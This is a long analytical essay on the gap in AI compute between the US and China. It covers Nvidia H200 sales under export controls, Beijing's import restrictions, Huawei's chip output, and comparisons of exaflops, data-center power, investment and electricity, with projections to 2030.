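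The first licensed H200s reached China in the quarter that ended on July 26, and Nvidia said they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data center revenue. The next quarter's $2.4 billion of Hopper products brought the total to less than $3.3 billion before Nvidia stopped shipping. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would buy fewer than 110,000 H200s, with about an eighth of the computing power Epoch expects from Huawei's 2026 chips.

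Beijing was allowing in a limited number of Nvidia H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. It also cites a July report by The Information that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. This policy would let labs use Nvidia chips where Chinese ones are weakest, while reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

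In the same story, two unnamed people said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission. Those chips would have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the sales to China that Nvidia reported. Nvidia may have recorded the sales under another country, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. The story is therefore better evidence that Beijing was holding chips back than of the number involved.

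In August 2025, Beijing was already pressing Chinese companies, especially those tied to the government, to stop buying from Nvidia, according to reports cited by Fortune (2025). That month, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had US licenses for the H20 but that it had shipped none under them. The licenses were only a few weeks old, so the lack of shipments was weak evidence of Chinese resistance.

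Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. A source cited by AsiaOne said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters had earlier reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Much of the shift to domestic chips in 2026 was therefore due to Beijing's pressure rather than customers' preference for Huawei.

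McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. If so, Beijing should have welcomed the H200. It might still have been holding out for Blackwell, but a year of limited imports looks more like a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers.

That doesn't settle whether the US controls caused the policy. Washington's reversals on the H20 in 2025 gave Beijing a good reason not to rely on American supplies. The failure of the H200 policy suggests that offering more chips no longer reverses China's push for independence, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the US had never imposed the ban.

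### McGuire's three million chips

McGuire's objection to the H200 decision was that it would give China more compute than its own industry could make for years. He supposed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026. To avoid exaggerating their effect, he used a high estimate of Huawei's output:

| Year | Huawei chips assumed | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million Ascend 910Cs and 1 million Ascend 950s | 1.3 million |
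| 2027 | 4 million Ascend 950s | 2 million |

The H100e figures come from applying Epoch's chip speeds to McGuire's numbers. Three million H200s would provide 3 million H100e, more than Huawei would make in either 2026 or 2027. McGuire concluded that China's annual production would not reach that level until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He left out smaller Chinese chipmakers, but adding the 20% of Chinese output that Epoch attributes to them wouldn't change the result for either year.

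His assumption about Huawei has held up well. Epoch later estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026, halfway between his middle case of 1 million and his high case of 2 million.

McGuire's assumption about Nvidia has not held up. Nvidia would have needed to ship 6 million H200s to American customers to sell China 3 million under the rule issued a month later. By McGuire's own figures, it made about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, and only a fifth were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. His calculation showed the danger of unlimited sales but greatly overstated how many chips the policy would allow, even before Beijing restricted imports.

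McGuire assumes Huawei would make the same number of chips with or without competition from Nvidia. A defender of sales could also object to this assumption, since it contradicts the backfire argument, but Huawei would have to lose a great deal of production to offset 3 million H200s. Suppose the sales stopped Huawei from making any AI chips from 2026 on. Even if its output would otherwise have kept growing 1.7-fold a year, China would have more compute for over two years than it would without the sales.

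Selling China large numbers of American chips is therefore hard to justify as a way to limit its compute in the next few years. The better argument for these sales is that they might keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology for much longer, an effect that chip counts don't measure.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Data on Huawei's orders from each customer, before and after each rule, would help most in answering this question. If companies on the Entity List switched to Huawei's Ascend chips well before similar companies that could still buy from Nvidia, the controls probably caused the switch. Pressure from Beijing is the more likely cause if both groups switched when Chinese officials told them to. Figures from before October 2022 would also show how fast Huawei was already growing.

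There is much less public data. According to Geopolitechs, Huawei said its Ascend cloud service grew from 321 to 1,714 customers in the year to August 2025. That year included Z.ai's listing and the temporary ban on the H20, so the increase fits the argument that the controls backfired. But Tao said China's daily use of AI tokens had grown 300-fold since early 2024, so Huawei would probably have gained many customers even without the controls. Huawei's figures also don't show how much each customer bought or whether it had previously used Nvidia.

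Production figures are just as hard to interpret, because some of Huawei's growth in 2025 came from stockpiled foreign parts rather than from improvements in Chinese manufacturing funded by new customers.

Graylin argues that the controls do hamper Chinese companies at the frontier, but that these companies have now organized themselves around the restrictions, so tightening them further would achieve less. He calls the policy "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". The shortages and labs' continued use of Nvidia chips abroad are good evidence that it is working narrowly. His claim that it is losing ground more broadly is a forecast about Chinese technology that 2026 production figures can't confirm.

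Production in 2027 will be more informative, because Epoch expects Huawei's foreign parts to run out in 2026. The backfire argument will look much stronger if Chinese factories then supply enough memory and dies for Huawei's computing output to keep growing. If output stalls while customers are still waiting for chips, it will be hard to argue that a lack of customers was Huawei's main constraint.

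## How far behind the United States is China in compute, and is the gap widening?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is probably widening, though China looks much closer in data-center power and, by some forecasts, is catching up there.

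### Counting chips

Epoch was able to trace the chips through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. The Taiwanese site yam News reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on slower chips. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. That doesn't prove China's share fell, since other countries' shares could have fallen instead.

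Other estimates of China's share at around the end of 2025 run from 5% to 14%, but they mostly differ in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put it at just over 5%, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies had bought openly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100e, about 14% of the world total, by adding smuggled chips, smaller Chinese chipmakers and chips rented abroad. Adding those categories to Epoch's figure one at a time explains most of the difference:

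| Category | H100e | Running share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought openly | 1.05 million | 5% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese makers | 200,000 | 6% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | 15% |

ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's total compute is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and got nearly the same total. Even the top of the range is less than the roughly 5 million H100e that Google alone owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, over 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China.

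Smuggling is the biggest source of uncertainty in these totals. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article from December 4, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming that figure refers to IT power, the chips would amount to about 1.2 million H100e if they were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all Blackwells. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 runs only through 2025, so chips smuggled this year could explain some of the difference. But if SemiAnalysis is right, China probably has more compute than most of the estimates suggest.

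Older figures are a poor guide to the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the US about 75% of the performance in its dataset and China 15%. That study covered known large clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that Epoch's Chinese cluster data are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence that China has since lost a third of its share.

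### Exaflops

Chinese officials report "intelligent computing" capacity in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. The industry ministry's total for the end of September was 2,592 exaflops (Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2,592 EFLOPS*), which is only about 2.6 million H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed.

That conversion assumes the ministry still counts 16-bit operations, as *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026) reports it did for its June figure. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so if the September total counted those, it would equal only 1.3 million H100e. American companies often advertise 4-bit speeds, which are higher still, and comparing those with a Chinese 16-bit total would greatly exaggerate the American lead.

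Official counts also disagree. For the end of June 2026, the ministry reported 2,185 exaflops, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). These differences matter more for growth rates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 exaflops for June 2025, and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) cites a National Data Administration figure of 1,590 for the end of 2025. Together, these two figures imply that China added about 800,000 H100e in six months, more than Epoch estimates Chinese chipmakers produced in all of 2025. Smuggling could explain some of that, but the two sources probably also counted different things.

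The end-2025 figure converts to 1.6 million H100e, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. So the official numbers may be roughly right, and they support the view that China is falling behind. The ministry's total grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both rates held for another year, China's share of the world total would fall by about a quarter.

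### Gigawatts

China looks much closer to the United States in data-center power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), SemiAnalysis's September count of more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, found over 24 gigawatts of capacity. It forecasts that the US will have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 2.3 times as much.

The SemiAnalysis count covers data centers of all kinds, including those that store files, host websites or run phone networks. State-owned telecom companies still own a third of China's capacity. Many racks are also empty. The industry ministry put average occupancy across China's computing facilities at 71.4% in June.

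The difference in chips matters even more than the difference in power. A gigawatt of Ascend 910Cs does about 40% as much computing as a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips, so even if both countries devoted the same share of their power to AI, a US lead of 2.3 to 1 in power would become a lead of nearly 6 to 1 in compute.

Power forecasts also show the gap widening in absolute terms but narrowing in relative terms. The International Energy Agency put US data center capacity at 52 gigawatts and China's at 28 at the end of 2025, and expects 100 and 67 by 2030, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). The difference would grow from 24 gigawatts to 33, but US capacity would fall from 1.9 times China's to 1.5 times. The ratio is usually more useful for comparing what the two countries' labs can do.

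### Investment

China's draft national plan for data centers, at about 2 trillion yuan (US$295 billion) over five years, is small by American standards. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026, according to JRJ's *Moody's Expects Five Big US Cloud Companies and CoreWeave to Spend Over $1 Trillion* (2026). At that rate, they would spend the Chinese plan's five-year total in less than five months. At least 80% of the plan's technology would come from Chinese suppliers, so much of the money would go to companies that already can't meet demand.

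Chinese companies are spending more than the national plan would. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that AI investment will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), based on 13 companies' results and spending guidance from the major cloud and telecom firms. Some of this may overlap with the national plan, because the companies include state telecom firms. ByteDance, a private company, plans to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Moody's.

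It's unclear whether the spending gap will widen in 2027. Moody's expects the six American companies to spend just over $1 trillion. Rhodium expects Chinese spending to reach $193 billion, which would narrow the US lead slightly, from 5.8 times Chinese spending to about 5.2 times. But Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend only $165 billion, up from $140 billion in 2026, which would widen the lead to about 6 times.

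Companies in both countries are running short of cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had negative free cash flow of 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The five largest American cloud companies had only $14 billion in free cash flow in the same period, compared with $191 billion in all of 2025. The American companies can borrow heavily in the bond market. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and share sales, so a fall in the stock market could slow them down sooner.

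### Does a yuan buy more compute?

Moody's argues that spending totals overstate the American advantage because the same money builds more in China. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, buildings and cooling cost much less per megawatt there, land and labor are cheaper, and regional governments offer subsidies, tax breaks and quick approvals.

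This is convincing for buildings but not for chips. Suppose an American company spends $70 million on Nvidia B300s and $30 million on the building that holds them, and a Chinese company wants the same amount of compute from Ascend 950DTs. (The American split is invented.) At Epoch's assumed prices, the Ascends cost 2.5 times as much per H100e, for a total of $175 million. They also need more than four times as much power, so even at half the American cost per megawatt, the building costs about $65 million. In total, the Chinese company spends about $240 million, compared with the American company's $100 million.

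Moody's argument is much stronger for inference that depends on memory bandwidth. On the same assumptions, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar, and the Ascends use only about 1.7 times as much power to provide it. Cheaper construction would bring the Chinese company's total cost to slightly under $100 million.

### Electricity

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. According to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026), China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. Everlyn and colleagues report that China routinely finishes 100-megawatt data centers in under a year. American developers may wait much longer for a grid connection, and the International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced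 economies.

OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" threatens American leadership in AI. Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply.

Musk's prediction would make sense if China had plenty of chips. A data center's compute is limited by its chips or its power, whichever runs out first. With unlimited chips, China could match the compute of one American gigawatt with about 2.5 gigawatts of 910Cs or 4.3 gigawatts of 950DTs. That would be wasteful, but China is adding power so quickly that it could probably supply the extra electricity.

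The supply of chips, rather than electricity, currently limits China's AI compute, so another power station in Inner Mongolia would add almost nothing to it. All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need two to three gigawatts, while China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. Two-thirds of that planned growth is renewable, and solar and wind farms usually produce far less than their rated capacity, but they would still leave China with much more new power than the chips could use.

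Cheap power makes inefficient chips less expensive to run. Tao reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large data centers that use domestic chips. A 950DT uses about 22,000 kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling, which would cost $1,100 at an assumed five cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving that bill would save $550 a year on a chip that costs around $20,000. The saving helps the operator's margins but is too small to change which chips are worth buying.

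Power shortages could narrow the gap sooner by slowing the United States down. Moody's expects shortages of chips and power to make American data centers slower and more expensive to build in 2027. However, Nvidia claims, according to Epoch AI, that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Even if the real improvement were half that, American companies could more than double their compute at a site without using more electricity.

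### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's best chip is now nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch projects that the ratio will reach about 17.5 in 2027. The exact gap is uncertain. In 2028, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra could be 9 to 18 times as fast as the competing Huawei chip, because it might be anywhere from no faster than Rubin to twice as fast.

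Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next manufacturing process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Nvidia is also adding die area, but its transistors are packed about twice as densely. The 970 should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

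Memory should become less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. Whether this narrows the gap in total output depends on which memory one counts:

| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, all sources of memory | Just under 4% | No central estimate |
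| Computing power, Chinese-made HBM only | About 0.5% | About 1% |
| Memory bandwidth, Chinese-made HBM only | 1.4% | 3.2% |

Huawei is catching up when only Chinese-made HBM is counted, especially in the bandwidth it needs for inference. But most of its 2026 chips use memory from other sources. If it lost those sources, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, little more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output would have grown from 23 million to nearly 100 million. That is too pessimistic a forecast, because Huawei could keep making chips like the 950PR with slower Chinese memory. Smuggled HBM could also raise its output, but Epoch calculates that even if smuggled HBM were ten times the domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

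In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch assumes that Chinese factories start high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers at 18 times the rate at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s that year, up to 20 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei's plan for the years after that is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits to fit in more transistors without finer lithography. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. It hopes to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a much finer process than Huawei's.

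Stacking large chips is hard because every layer has to work. If 70% of dies the size of a phone processor are good, about half of two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter AI dies would be good, and about 1% of two-layer stacks would work, not counting damage from bonding. Makers can test dies and discard bad ones before bonding, but they would still throw away most of the large dies.

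### The case for faster Chinese progress

Software may be China's best chance of beating these forecasts, since H100e counts leave it out. Epoch cites a SemiAnalysis test in which changing only the inference software made the same Nvidia system nearly five times as fast. Huawei's less mature software may have more room to improve, and Chinese labs are working on its faults. They also publish many of their designs, which helps Huawei plan chips around them. But Nvidia gets similar feedback from many more customers, and its engineers can also read much of what Chinese labs publish.

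China's strength in packaging should also help it stack chips. The memory maker YMTC already bonds layers in its flash storage, and US export controls don't cover most bonding machines. China accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier of those machines, in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. If Huawei learns to stack large dies sooner than planned, its chips could improve faster than Epoch expects, though SMIC would have to make more dies for each chip.

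Larger systems could also help. Huawei planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 linked chips in the last quarter of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Systems this large suit mixture-of-experts models, but data traveling between distant chips passes through shared links that can get congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how serious the congestion is.

Renting abroad could add compute much sooner than any of these. Before the November rule on remote access, Everlyn and colleagues projected that Chinese cloud companies would double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That much capacity, filled with Blackwells, could provide over 4 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has now. The new rule makes this much less likely, but US policy has changed often. In its December 2 note, *Recursive Self-Denial*,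 Rhodium Group considers both a deal with China and strict enforcement, and thinks something in between is more likely than either.

### What less compute means for Chinese models

If American compute has grown at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, a sevenfold gap means the US had as much compute as China has today about a year and a half ago. The gap between models may be shorter, as DeepSeek researchers reportedly think Chinese models are only three to six months behind the best American ones. Everlyn and colleagues go further, placing China "at the frontier of the global model race" and citing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

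Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in compute would suggest, partly because labs that are behind need fewer experiments. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A lab that knows roughly what worked elsewhere, from papers or from the outputs of a rival's models, can skip many of the failed experiments. This helps less as a lab gets closer to the frontier, where it has to find out for itself which ideas work.

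Chinese labs also save compute when developing their models. Z.ai, for example, reused the GLM-5 base model for three later versions. This was enough to keep Z.ai close to American labs in coding, but its models did less well in general knowledge, which a model learns mostly in pretraining.

The shortage is clearest in inference. Z.ai and Moonshot both had to stop selling subscriptions in 2026, and Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices explain part of that gap, but turning customers away also reduces revenue, which leaves a company less money for its next model.

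Chinese labs can get around some of the chip shortage by publishing their models' weights, because companies elsewhere can then run the models on their own hardware. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread. Z.ai and Moonshot can therefore gain foreign users without finding chips to serve them, though the company running the model may keep most of what those users pay.

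Chinese labs' lag of a few months also partly reflects their use of American chips. Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips to train Kimi K3, so the model's quality is weak evidence of how far behind Chinese labs would be if they could train only on Chinese chips.
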